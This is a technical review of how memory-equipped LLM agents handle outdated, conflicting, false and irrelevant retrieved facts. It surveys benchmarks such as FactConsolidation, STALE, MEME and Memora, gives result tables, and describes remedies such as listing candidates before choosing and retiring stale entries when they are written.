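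An agent that faces all these tasks could keep more than one kind of store. Garg and colleagues propose sending causal accounts to one type of memory and personal details to another. *Choosing How to Remember* (2026) describes a system that selects a linear, graph or hierarchical structure for each part of a conversation. The selection adds a step that can fail, so a builder should first check whether a single store is enough.

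A small test on the builder's own material can show this before the agent has users. The builder can write 50 realistic statements with conditions, numbers or exceptions, place them in conversations of normal length, and run those conversations through the framework. The builder can then count how many details survived in the stored entries, and how many the agent can find when searching with realistic questions.

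## When the agent retrieves an old fact beside a new one, or a false one

A search may return the right entry along with an older version of the same fact, text unrelated to the question, or a statement that was never true. The model that reads the results then has to decide which entries to use.

### A test built from numbered facts

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) introduced the benchmark MemoryAgentBench in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. One of its tasks, FactConsolidation, tests how agents handle explicit conflicts between facts. The researchers built it from pairs of statements, one true and one rewritten to contradict it. They put the rewritten statement later, numbered every statement, and joined many pairs into histories of 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. They told the agents that newer facts have larger numbers and that they should use the newest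 fact when facts conflict.

A single-step question requires one fact, such as the country where something was created. A multi-step question, such as where a person's spouse died, requires several linked facts, any of which may have a newer version.

On histories of 262,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini did best, with 78% on single-step questions and 28% on multi-step ones. GPT-4o scored 60% and 5%, although its window held only the most recent 128,000 tokens. A BM25 search that passed ten passages to GPT-4o-mini scored 48% and 3%, Mem0 18% and 2%, and Zep 7% and 3%. These figures may understate what Mem0 and Zep can do. To limit costs, the researchers split the histories into pieces of 4,096 tokens for these two systems, instead of the 512 they used for simple search. Zep's design also relies on dates, which the numbered statements don't have.

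Search seems to work for single-step questions. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) reports that with histories of 6,000 and 32,000 tokens, the top ten retrieved entries always contained the answer in all six memory systems tested. For multi-step questions, they contained it only 28 to 37% of the time in the shorter histories and 17 to 19% in the longer ones. If the store kept every statement, a wrong answer to a single-step question is therefore more likely to come from the model reading the entries than from the search.

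The task is artificial. One reviewer of the benchmark called it "boutique", and real conflicting statements seldom have serial numbers. Hu, Wang and McAuley replied that it is very hard to build a realistic history of more than 100,000 tokens and label exactly what an agent should forget. With serial numbers, though, nobody can dispute which statement is newer.

### More retrieved text, fewer correct answers

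In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used the single-step questions to separate finding an update from using it. Their main history had 455 statements and 100 questions. It contained an old and a new version of the fact for 74 questions, and only one version for the other 26. BM25 ranked the statements, and the software added the highest-ranked ones until they filled a set number of tokens, then put them back in chronological order. The reader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

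| Retrieved text | Average number of statements | Accuracy, all 100 questions | 74 questions with an old version | 26 questions without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4.2 | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 8.6 | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 tokens | 17.0 | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 33.6 | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

For every question, the retrieved text contained both the newest statement, which was the right answer, and the old version at every length, even 64 tokens. The model was already choosing wrongly between them at that length, and the unrelated statements in the longer sets seem to have made the choice even harder.

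At 512 tokens, the model missed 14 questions it had answered correctly at 64, and correctly answered one it had missed. In ten of the 14, it switched to a familiar real-world answer, such as ice hockey or France, and in the other four it replied "UNKNOWN". With a longer history of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% at 64 tokens to 58% at 512.

### The same amount of text, with and without the old fact

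Longer text and conflicting text can each cause errors, so Poikarayil and colleagues also compared sets of equal size. For each of the 74 questions with an old version of the statement, they tested the model with two sets of four statements. One set held the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The other set replaced one of the unrelated statements with the old version.

One question asks who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. In the history, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The model had instructions to use only the supplied statements, even when they contradicted world knowledge, and to treat higher-numbered statements as newer. With the Kyd statement and three unrelated ones, the model answered "Thomas Kyd". When the Beaumarchais statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, the model answered "Pierre Beaumarchais", although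 the newer Kyd statement was still there.

This substitution lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 74 questions from 100% to 44.6%. Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model, fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases across both models where a correct answer became wrong, the model gave the old value. Both sets were about equally long, so length can't explain the difference.

The models may have preferred the old value because it was familiar from training rather than because it was old. The newer statements include claims that Germany is in Africa and that Oderzo is the capital of Australia. Without any retrieved text, Qwen2.5-7B answered none of the 74 questions with the new value. Under an earlier prompt that encouraged the reply "UNKNOWN", it gave that reply to 34 of them even when no other statement conflicted with the newest one. Poikarayil and colleagues point out that a test with unfamiliar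 names, or with the true fact placed last, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The effect could be smaller for a personal assistant, because a model's training data doesn't include a user's old address. The size of the drop also depends on the model. Qwen3-14B ran with its thinking switched off, so the experiment doesn't show whether thinking would have prevented its nine errors.

### When the retrieved text is false

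In FactConsolidation, the right answer is whatever the newest statement gives, however absurd. An agent that always follows retrieved text will do well there but badly in ordinary use, where a false entry shouldn't override something the model correctly knows.

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested this choice on three sets of 500 questions in which the supplied text contradicts the true answer. They asked each question with an instruction to answer strictly from the text, and again with a warning that the text might be misleading and a request for the factually correct answer.

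They also built a method that adjusts the model's choice of each token. The software computes the token's probability in three ways: from the full prompt, from a prompt that asks the model to follow the most relevant passage, and from prompts that ask it to answer without the text. It then combines them:

final probability ∝ full prompt × (following the text / without the text)^λ

A positive λ moves the answer toward the text, a negative λ moves it toward the model's own knowledge, and zero leaves the full prompt's probability unchanged. The software keeps λ near zero when the text and the model's knowledge lead to similar predictions. When they differ, λ depends on the user's instruction and the confidence of each prediction. Before λ is applied, a filter checks for a stable answer from the model's own knowledge and uses it directly if the evidence for it is strong enough.

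On the questions with false text, this method raised accuracy over ordinary retrieval by up to 65.4 percentage points across five models. The method gives the model no new evidence, so in the cases it corrected, the model could already produce the right answer but had followed the false text.

The method needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. It also can't correct a false entry about a user, since the model has no independent knowledge to check it against. For such entries, the agent has to rely on a record of who supplied the information or ask the user.

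### When the text is irrelevant

Text can cause errors even when it doesn't contradict the answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built NoisyBench by taking questions from 11 existing datasets and adding one of three distractions: a random document, a random conversation from someone else's chat history, or a passage that a model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows the scores on MuSiQue, the set of multi-paragraph questions.

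| Reasoning model | No distraction | Random document | Random chat | Similar but unhelpful passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |

Random documents lowered the scores of three of these models by about 11 points. They barely changed Gemini-2.5-Pro's score, but the similar passages lowered it by 50 points. A memory search tends to produce this second kind of distraction because it selects entries that resemble the query. Random chats did more harm in a test where the agent uses software tools to serve retail customers, with Gemini-2.5-Pro's score falling from 74.8 to 40.0.

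Lee and colleagues report declines of up to 80% across all 11 datasets, but the 80% figure comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters. They also averaged the datasets with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and this model's score on the retail test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of its 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or by about 45%, which is still a large loss. Every model they tested did worse on average with each kind of distraction.

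### Does more reasoning protect the reader?

A model that thinks before answering could compare the retrieved entries, notice that two conflict and apply the rule about which to trust. It could also build a longer argument on a false premise. Studies have found evidence of both.

The clearest comparison is *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tests the same models with thinking on and off. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote six short passages for each of 6,828 multiple-choice science questions, two of them helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading. One question is which figure of speech appears in the remark that nobody goes to a restaurant anymore because it's too crowded. The correct answer is a paradox, but a misleading passage defines a paradox as an exaggeration made for effect.

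| Text added to the question | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Hunyuan-7B, thinking off | Hunyuan-7B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| Helpful passage | 90.3% | 97.1% | 81.6% | 89.3% |
| Irrelevant passage | 85.5% | 94.7% | 73.3% | 82.5% |
| Misleading passage | 76.2% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Two misleading passages | 74.9% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
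| Helpful and misleading passage | 85.8% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking makes misinformation more harmful, and the drops in score support this. One misleading passage lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.4 points with thinking on and 10.2 with it off. Hunyuan-7B's score fell by 11.9 points with thinking on and 0.4 with it off.

The models were still more accurate with thinking on in 25 of the 26 comparisons. The exception was Hunyuan-7B with two misleading passages. Final accuracy therefore usually favors switching thinking on. But a thinking model can lose more accuracy when it retrieves false entries, which justifies more effort to keep them out of memory.

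The last row is closest to an agent that retrieves a right and a wrong entry together. There, thinking added 7.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 8.9 for Hunyuan-7B, far more than when the only passage was misleading. The thinking models seem to have used the correct text well, though they had also learned much of this science in training.

Lee and colleagues found that on questions with distractions, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model may write more when a question is already confusing it. Their benchmark also doesn't include the same models with thinking off. They also found that letting the models plan in several steps and use tools improved results on questions without distractions but worsened them on questions with distractions. A mistaken early step can lead the agent to search for more irrelevant text.

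How a model learns to reason may matter more than how much it reasons. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on questions with distractions. Its average score on questions with similar but unhelpful passages rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when the reward depended on the final answer, and to 33.4 when the model also earned a reward for picking out the useful information as it reasoned. Changing only the prompt raised the score to 25.0.

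Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning models. They generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles, retrieved five documents for each, and told the models they could say they didn't know. The table covers cases where the search missed at least one necessary document.

| Model | Reasoning model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
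| GPT-4.1 | No | 38.4% | 31.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 55.4% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 38.4% | 35.3% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 45.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | No | 33.3% | 36.6% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 29.7% | 18.3% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 41.3% | 25.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 35.7% | 25.7% | 38.6% |

GPT-5-mini gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-4.1-mini. But the two models were trained differently, so something other than reasoning may explain the gap. Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, made fewer errors than DeepSeek-R1 because it declined to answer more than half the time.

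The two results are compatible because the models faced different problems. In *IRB* the evidence was incomplete, and a careful model could detect the gap and decline to answer. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues supplied confidently worded false statements and required the models to choose one of the listed answers. Reasoning can reveal that the text doesn't answer the question, but it gives a model much less basis for rejecting a false answer that nothing else in the context contradicts.

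When memory entries explicitly conflict, the agent has both the correct entry and the rule for choosing it, so reasoning should help. Hu, Wang and McAuley compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, on shorter FactConsolidation histories.

| Model | Single-step, 6,000 tokens | Single-step, 32,000 tokens | Multi-step, 6,000 tokens | Multi-step, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 88% | 28% | 10% |
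| o4-mini | 100% | 61% | 80% | 14% |

In the short history, o4-mini answered every single-step question correctly and got nearly three times as many multi-step questions right as GPT-4o. In the longer one, its advantage on multi-step questions almost disappeared, and it did much worse on single-step ones. GPT-5-mini scored 78% and 28% on a history eight times as long, which suggests that newer reasoning models cope better with length. None of these studies covers today's flagship models, so the size of the problem in those models is uncertain.

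The evidence favours leaving thinking on and supplying few entries when a reader has to choose between conflicting ones. It doesn't support relying on thinking to catch a false entry that stands alone. The equal-size test by Poikarayil and colleagues still needs to be repeated on one model with thinking on and off. The closest result comes from the file-locking task, where fresh reasoning helped agents respond to a change that had made their own earlier notes outdated.

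### Retrieving less and giving clearer instructions

The easiest remedy is to retrieve fewer entries. Going from 512 tokens to 64 raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 13 points on the shorter history and 11 on the longer one, but the model still chose wrongly on about three-quarters of the conflicts in the shorter history. A small set can also leave out entries needed to answer a question, as MemFail found with preferences spread over several conversations.

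Telling the model more firmly to prefer newer facts did little to improve accuracy. When Hu, Wang and McAuley told GPT-4.1-mini to always overwrite an earlier fact with the later one, single-step accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, and multi-step accuracy fell from 5% to 4%. When they told it to replace a fact only if the later statement explicitly negated it, single-step accuracy fell to 28%.

### Listing the candidates, then choosing the newest

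Comparing two serial numbers is trivial for ordinary code. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, therefore split the reader's work into stages:

1. BM25 finds the ten statements that best match the question.
2. A model lists every statement about the same subject and relation, with its number and the answer it gives, but doesn't choose among them.
3. Code returns the answer from the statement with the largest number.

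For the question about *The Marriage of Figaro*, the second stage should produce two candidates, Beaumarchais and Kyd, with the higher number attached to Kyd. The code then returns Kyd, regardless of what the model learned in training.

Reddy and Challaram compared this method with answering directly from the same ten statements, and with a version in which a model makes the final choice from the list. The table shows results only for GPT-4o-mini on single-step questions, with 100 questions at each length.

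| Method | 6,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 262,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63% | 70% | 75% | 61% | 67.2% |
| Model lists candidates, model chooses | 70% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 76.0% |
| Model lists candidates, code chooses | 71% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 78.0% |

The first version of the paper, *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, compared only the first and last rows and recommended having code make the choice. The revised version added the middle row, which shows that listing the candidates accounts for 8.8 of the 10.8 points gained, and using code for only 2.0. At 262,000 tokens, where the total gain was largest, code added nothing. A model given a clean list of two candidates can usually pick the newer one.

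The comparison leaves some doubt about why listing helps, because the direct answers also used a higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random), a different prompt and a different output format. Code has other advantages, since it always makes the same choice from the same list and a developer can record and check each decision.

Most of the remaining errors arose before the agent chose between the old and new facts. In an informal check of about 30 wrong answers, Reddy and Challaram attributed roughly a quarter to statements about the wrong subject and another quarter to a misunderstood relation. In about a tenth, the new fact wasn't among the ten retrieved statements.

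For multi-step questions, Reddy and Challaram's method divides the question into single steps and settles the conflict at each step before using the answer in the next search. At 262,000 tokens, the method scored 27% with GPT-4o-mini and 41% with GPT-4o, which they compare with a previous best of 7%. However, GPT-5-mini, a newer model, scored 28% by reading the whole history, about the same as the method with GPT-4o-mini.

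The extra steps can also lower the score of a model that doesn't need them. The step-by-step method lowered o4-mini's score from 80% to 52% with 6,000 tokens, but raised it from 14% to 42% with 32,000 tokens.

### Settling the conflict in the store

An agent that compares old and new entries at every question can make a different mistake each time. The framework can instead remove the old entry, or mark it as outdated, before the model reads the retrieved entries. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) tested removal on FactConsolidation with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Removal improved both models' results on single-step questions by a wide margin.

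On multi-step questions, removing older statements at first made the results worse. GPT-4o-mini correctly extracted both necessary groups of facts for only 34 of 100 questions, and usually merged different relations into one group. Keeping only the newest statement in such a group can delete a fact that the question still needs, so the safety of removal depends on how accurately entries are grouped.

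Marking an outdated or disputed entry is less risky than deleting it. *LatticeMind* (2026) describes a memory for teams of agents that compares two conflicting entries by their evidence and age, marks one as current, and keeps the other marked as superseded or contested. An agent can then receive only current entries by default and look up the older ones when a question concerns the past.

*MoM* (2026) gives some evidence for recording the decision. In each of 140 trials, two reports gave different locations for the same object, with no indication of which was newer or more trustworthy. A later check established the correct location. Answers were correct 97.9% of the time when the store recorded both locations and then the result of the check. When the model instead reread the raw reports for each question, it detected the conflict in 96.4% of cases before the check but gave the right location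 only 57.1% of the time afterwards. With Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep, answers were correct 39.3% of the time, and in most trials the software discarded one of the reports when the second arrived.

A store that always keeps the latest report would have given a confident answer before the check and been right half the time by chance. *MemTxn* (2026) notes that a newest-wins rule selects entries by date, which doesn't establish that they are true. If someone plants a false entry today, the rule will select it over a correct one from last week.

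Some conflicts have no single right answer. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 cases in which a user's behaviour, preferences or sources of information disagree. For example, a user may prefer quiet restaurants with family and lively ones with friends, and the later statement shouldn't replace the earlier one. Such conflicts are also hard to detect from the wording, and a detector that looked for opposed words found only 18.1% of them.

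The newest entry can also be the wrong one for the question. Reddy and Challaram tried their method on 45 LongMemEval questions about information that had changed, using conversation dates in place of serial numbers. The method answered 26 correctly and direct answering 29, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the questions that only direct answering got right, one asked for the previous value and another required combining facts from an earlier period.

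An assistant might store a user's old and new office addresses with dates. When the user asks where the office is, code can choose the newer address. When the user asks which address to put on an expense claim from February, before the move, the assistant needs the older one. The agent therefore has to identify whether a question is about the present or the past before it applies a rule. Choosing the newer entry also doesn't help when a later event makes an entry false but nobody states a new value, because no newer entry exists.

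## Retiring memories that events have made false

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains implicit conflict with an example. A user tells an assistant that they enjoy riding a bike to work every day, and the assistant stores this. Months later the user writes, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday," and asks how to recover. Then they ask for a plan for getting to the office. The message about the leg doesn't mention cycling, so there is no new entry about the commute for a program to compare with the old one. The assistant has to infer that a person with a broken leg can't cycle.

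In some implicit conflicts, two messages are about the same fact. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle might later mention setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, without saying they have left Seattle. In others, a change to one fact affects another that depends on it. A user who cycles might mention breaking a leg, which could stop them from cycling. This second kind of conflict is harder to detect because no message connects the two facts.

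### Three ways to ask about a changed fact

Chao and colleagues built the STALE benchmark from 400 scenarios, half with a same-fact change and half with a spreading one. For each scenario, a language model wrote an old statement and a later one that made it false without denying it. After automatic checks and human review, the researchers placed both statements in a history of 50 conversations, about 152,000 tokens long. They then asked three questions, which for a user with a broken leg look like this:

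- A direct question asks whether the user still commutes by bike.
- A question that assumes the old state asks for a new scenic cycling route, since the user enjoys cycling to work.
- A practical request mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and wants to know the best way to get there.

The table shows the share of acceptable answers. Most of the scores are from the original study, but the Claude Opus 4.6 score is from a later table in the benchmark's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, by the GitHub user icedreamc. LightMem and Mem0 are memory frameworks that ran on GPT-4o-mini.

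| System | Overall | Direct: same fact | Direct: spreading | Assumes old state: same fact | Assumes old state: spreading | Practical: same fact | Practical: spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7% | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7% | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3% | 50.5% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 36.5% |
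| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3% | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% |
| LightMem | 17.8% | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| Mem0 | 8.3% | 17.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models, but its score on same-fact changes fell from 92% on direct questions to 30% when the question assumed the old state. The model could usually tell that the user had moved, but it still gave advice for the old city if the question assumed the user still lived there. People often build assumptions into their questions, so this weakness matters in ordinary use.

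The direct questions may also overstate the models' ability. Asking whether someone "still" cycles suggests that something may have changed, and in STALE something has always changed. A system that treated every old memory as doubtful would answer all the direct questions correctly. The practical requests are a better guide to everyday behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% on them for same-fact changes and 55% for spreading changes.

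Some of the expected answers rest on debatable inferences. In one spreading change, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. Chao and colleagues take this to mean that the user no longer lives there, though the user could be on holiday. The automatic grading seems sound, since the judge model agreed with human graders on 95.8% of 240 checked responses and was usually too strict when it disagreed.

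Chao and colleagues ran five existing memory frameworks on GPT-4o-mini, and only LightMem clearly beat the same model without a framework. Mem0, LiCoMemory, Zep and A-MEM scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, slightly below the model alone. The model alone had one advantage. The full history didn't fit in its context window, so the researchers removed unrelated conversations and always kept the two that mattered, while the frameworks had to store and find the relevant statements themselves.

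### New evidence retrieved but not used

According to LightMem's records, its search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time for the direct questions and those that assumed the old state. Even when it did, LightMem failed on 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of those that assumed the old state. The old entry usually ranked first in the results because its wording was closer to the question's.

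When the new evidence arrived, LightMem's software looked up three similar entries, and in 60.5% of cases these included the old evidence. But the model marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. The store therefore kept both statements without showing which one still held, and whichever model read them later had to choose between them.

In one scenario, a user who had lived in Seattle for years later described settling into a new place in Austin. LightMem answered correctly when asked directly whether the user still lived in Seattle. When it was next asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, its search ranked the old entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and its answer began with advice about Seattle.

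Ranking alone doesn't explain the failures. For the practical requests, the old entry came first only 25.5% of the time, yet when the search had found the new evidence, 78.6% of the answers failed. Chao and colleagues also measured attention in two Qwen models that read the whole history. They found little sign that the models connected the later conversation with the earlier one as they read. Correct answers to practical requests tended to come with more attention to the new conversation relative to the old, though this doesn't prove that the attention caused them.

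Newer models show a similar gap between noticing a conflict and acting on it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicting memories with no clear resolution. The models were better at recognising a conflict than at expressing suitable doubt or asking the user to clarify.

### When one fact depends on another

In STALE, the model has to infer from common sense that one fact depends on another. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) states the dependency outright, which should be easier. Its Cascade task uses rules such as "if health condition changes to high blood pressure, switch medication to Thrynexol", an invented drug. A later conversation reports the new condition, and the question asks which medication the user takes. In the Absence task, the user has said that one fact depends on another, but not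 what the dependent fact becomes when the other changes. If a user's commute depends on where they live and they move house, the correct answer is that the commute is now uncertain.

The benchmark has 100 histories of about 35,000 tokens, half about a person's life and half about a software project. A system earns credit on these two tasks only if it answers correctly both before and after the change. A system that always expressed doubt would therefore fail them, though it would pass STALE's direct questions.

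Jung and colleagues tested six systems, all using GPT-4.1-mini: Mem0, Zep's Graphiti software, two kinds of plain search, and two agents that keep notes in files. The conference abstract reports their average accuracy as 2.9% on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence. They averaged 62% when they only had to repeat an unchanged fact word for word.

The systems failed at different stages. BM25, Graphiti and both file-based agents kept the change event, but it didn't reach the model that answered. Embedding search and Mem0 did retrieve the event, but the model still gave the old value. In a separate test, Jung and colleagues retrieved up to 40 entries instead of five, but accuracy on Cascade stayed at 2% or below. With 20 or 40 entries, the retrieved text contained both the rule and the change in 45% of Cascade failures and 84% of Absence failures.

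Telling the model how to reason about a change helped when the system had retrieved the change, but did little when it hadn't. The standard prompt had asked only for a value. In a trial on 20 histories, Jung and colleagues instead told the model to identify the rule, check whether the fact it depended on had changed, and then answer. With embedding search, accuracy rose to 34% on Cascade and 41% on Absence. But when the researchers used the same instructions for every question, accuracy on word-for-word recall fell from 95% to 55%.

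The largest improvement came from a simple agent that kept all its facts in one text file. Jung and colleagues changed the model that managed the file but always used Claude Sonnet 4 to answer the questions.

| Model managing the file | Word-for-word recall | Full history of a changing fact | Cascade | Absence | Cost per history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 70% | 0% | 7% | $0.07 |
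| GPT-5 | 25% | 15% | 0% | 30% | $0.25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 90% | 25% | 13% | 11% | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60% | 20% | 32% | 59% | $4.54 |

When Opus 4.7 first stored a fact, it noted which other fact it depended on. When a fact changed, the agent searched the file for notes that named it and wrote the new value in place. It could then answer a later question from a single sentence. This approach cost about 70 times as much as using GPT-4.1-mini, and the agent became worse at exact recall and at listing a fact's past values. Part of that loss is expected, because overwriting a value can erase the record of earlier ones.

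Opus 4.7 scored at most 4% on either task when it ran inside Mem0 or Graphiti. Jung and colleagues explain that these systems break text into short facts or connections and drop the words that show one fact depends on another. Without those words, even a strong model can't update the dependent fact. The frameworks in MemFail lost conditions in much the same way.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, ran MEME with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They counted MEME's questions differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of Jung and colleagues.

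| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini, Cascade | GPT-4o-mini, Absence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Cascade | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed evidence, in order | 1.8% | 36.2% | 82.3% | 91.5% |
| The whole history | 3.7% | 9.2% | 48.2% | 23.9% |
| Results from eight memory systems | 1.2–7.3% | 8.5–12.3% | 3.1–9.2% | 10.8–20.0% |

The newer model usually worked out the consequence when it was given the rule and the change together. It did so less often when it had to find them in the whole history, and very rarely when a memory system chose what it read. Bao and colleagues conclude that a capable model can often resolve changes from the original text, without a framework that updates stored entries. That seems right when the model sees the complete text, but their own system, which searches the unedited history, scored only 3.7% on Cascade with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.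 A similarity search tends to miss a remark about blood pressure when the question is about medication, because the question resembles the rule about medication much more closely.

### Whether reasoning keeps old memories out of the answer

A model that reasons before it answers might notice that some of its memories are out of date. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) tested four models with reasoning on and off. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates ten people who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or three months. The longest histories average 1,991 conversations. The people openly update or withdraw facts, so the changes are easier to recognise than those in STALE, but there are many more of them.

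An ordinary accuracy score gives credit for each correct item in an answer and ignores any outdated ones beside it. Memora's score, called forgetting-aware memory accuracy, subtracts a penalty for those. For each question, Uddin and colleagues list the current items that the answer must include and the outdated items that it must leave out:

score = share of current items included − w × share of outdated items used

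w = number of outdated items / number of all items

If the result is negative, the score is zero. Suppose a request for a book recommendation has four current items and two outdated ones. An answer that includes three of the current items and uses one of the outdated ones scores:

3/4 − (2/6 × 1/2) = 0.75 − 0.17 ≈ 0.58

Without the penalty, it would score 0.75. The formula always penalizes using an outdated item less than leaving out a current one. In this example, an omission lowers the score by 0.25 and an outdated item lowers it by 0.17. That may suit book recommendations, but for medical advice a developer would want a heavier penalty for outdated items.

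The penalty can change how systems rank. On the month-long histories, MemoryOS and A-MEM scored higher than Nemori before the penalty but lower after it, because Nemori used fewer outdated items.

The next table shows the published scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the three lengths of history. All six memory agents used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

| System | Recalling facts | Recommending | Combining facts |
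|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, reasoning off | 21.9 | 48.2 | 4.1 |
| Same models, reasoning on | 21.9 | 51.1 | 4.6 |
| Six memory agents | 39.8 | 46.1 | 9.2 |

Reasoning made almost no difference to recall but raised the average score for recommendations by about three points. Most of that gain came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved from 42.2 to 55.0, while GPT-5.2 barely changed. On questions that combine facts, such as how much of a budget remains, reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score from 4.9 to 8.2 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 5.1 to 2.2.

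The penalty is a more direct measure of whether the models used outdated memories. Averaged over the four models and all the tasks, it fell from about 8.5 points with reasoning off to 7.4 with it on, so reasoning seems to have reduced the use of old information a little. But the models read only as much of the history as fitted in their context windows, and the longer histories didn't fit, so they could have missed some updates entirely. That makes Memora a weak test of what reasoning does when both the old and the new fact are present. The MEME results suggest that reasoning can help a good deal in that case, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash differs from GPT-4o-mini in many other ways.

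Missing information also explains many of the memory agents' errors. Uddin and colleagues read 25 wrong answers from the best agent on each of three tasks. Incomplete retrieval caused all 25 errors in combining facts and 18 of the 25 in recall. In recommendation, however, 16 of the 25 errors came from an outdated preference. In one, the agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

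As histories grew from a week to three months, the average penalty for the memory agents, summed over the three tasks, rose from 18.2 to 29.5 points. An agent that keeps everything has more outdated entries to retrieve with each month of use. For the plain models with reasoning off, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points. Uddin and colleagues attribute that fall to the limited context window, which cut off both old and new facts.

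### Deciding at the time of writing

Since a later search may not find the change, a framework can look for its consequences as soon as it learns of it. Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMem that does this. It sorts memories into ten fixed areas of a user's life, such as health and mobility or routine and transport, each divided into narrower topics. When the user mentions the broken leg, CUPMem takes these steps:

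1. A model extracts what the message implies about the user's current situation and files it under health and mobility.
2. The model compares this with existing entries on the same topic and adds to or replaces them if necessary.
3. The model predicts which other areas the change could affect. A leg injury could affect transport, so the software gathers the old entries there, including the one about cycling. It also does a limited search of the rest of the store.
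4. For each old entry it has gathered, the model decides whether to keep it, retire it, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. The user can't cycle but hasn't said how they will travel instead, so "unknown" would suit the commute.
5. When a question arrives, the software checks what it assumes. It gives the answering model active entries as the current facts and retired ones only as history. If a question about cycling routes depends on a retired entry, the software blocks that assumption.

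The decision at step 4 happens once, and every later answer can use it. LightMem instead kept both entries, so it had to choose correctly between them for each answer.

| Question | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact: direct | 30.0% | 91.0% |
| Same fact: assumes old state | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Same fact: practical | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| Spreading: direct | 9.5% | 89.0% |
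| Spreading: assumes old state | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Spreading: practical | 1.5% | 43.0% |
| Overall | 8.7% | 68.0% |

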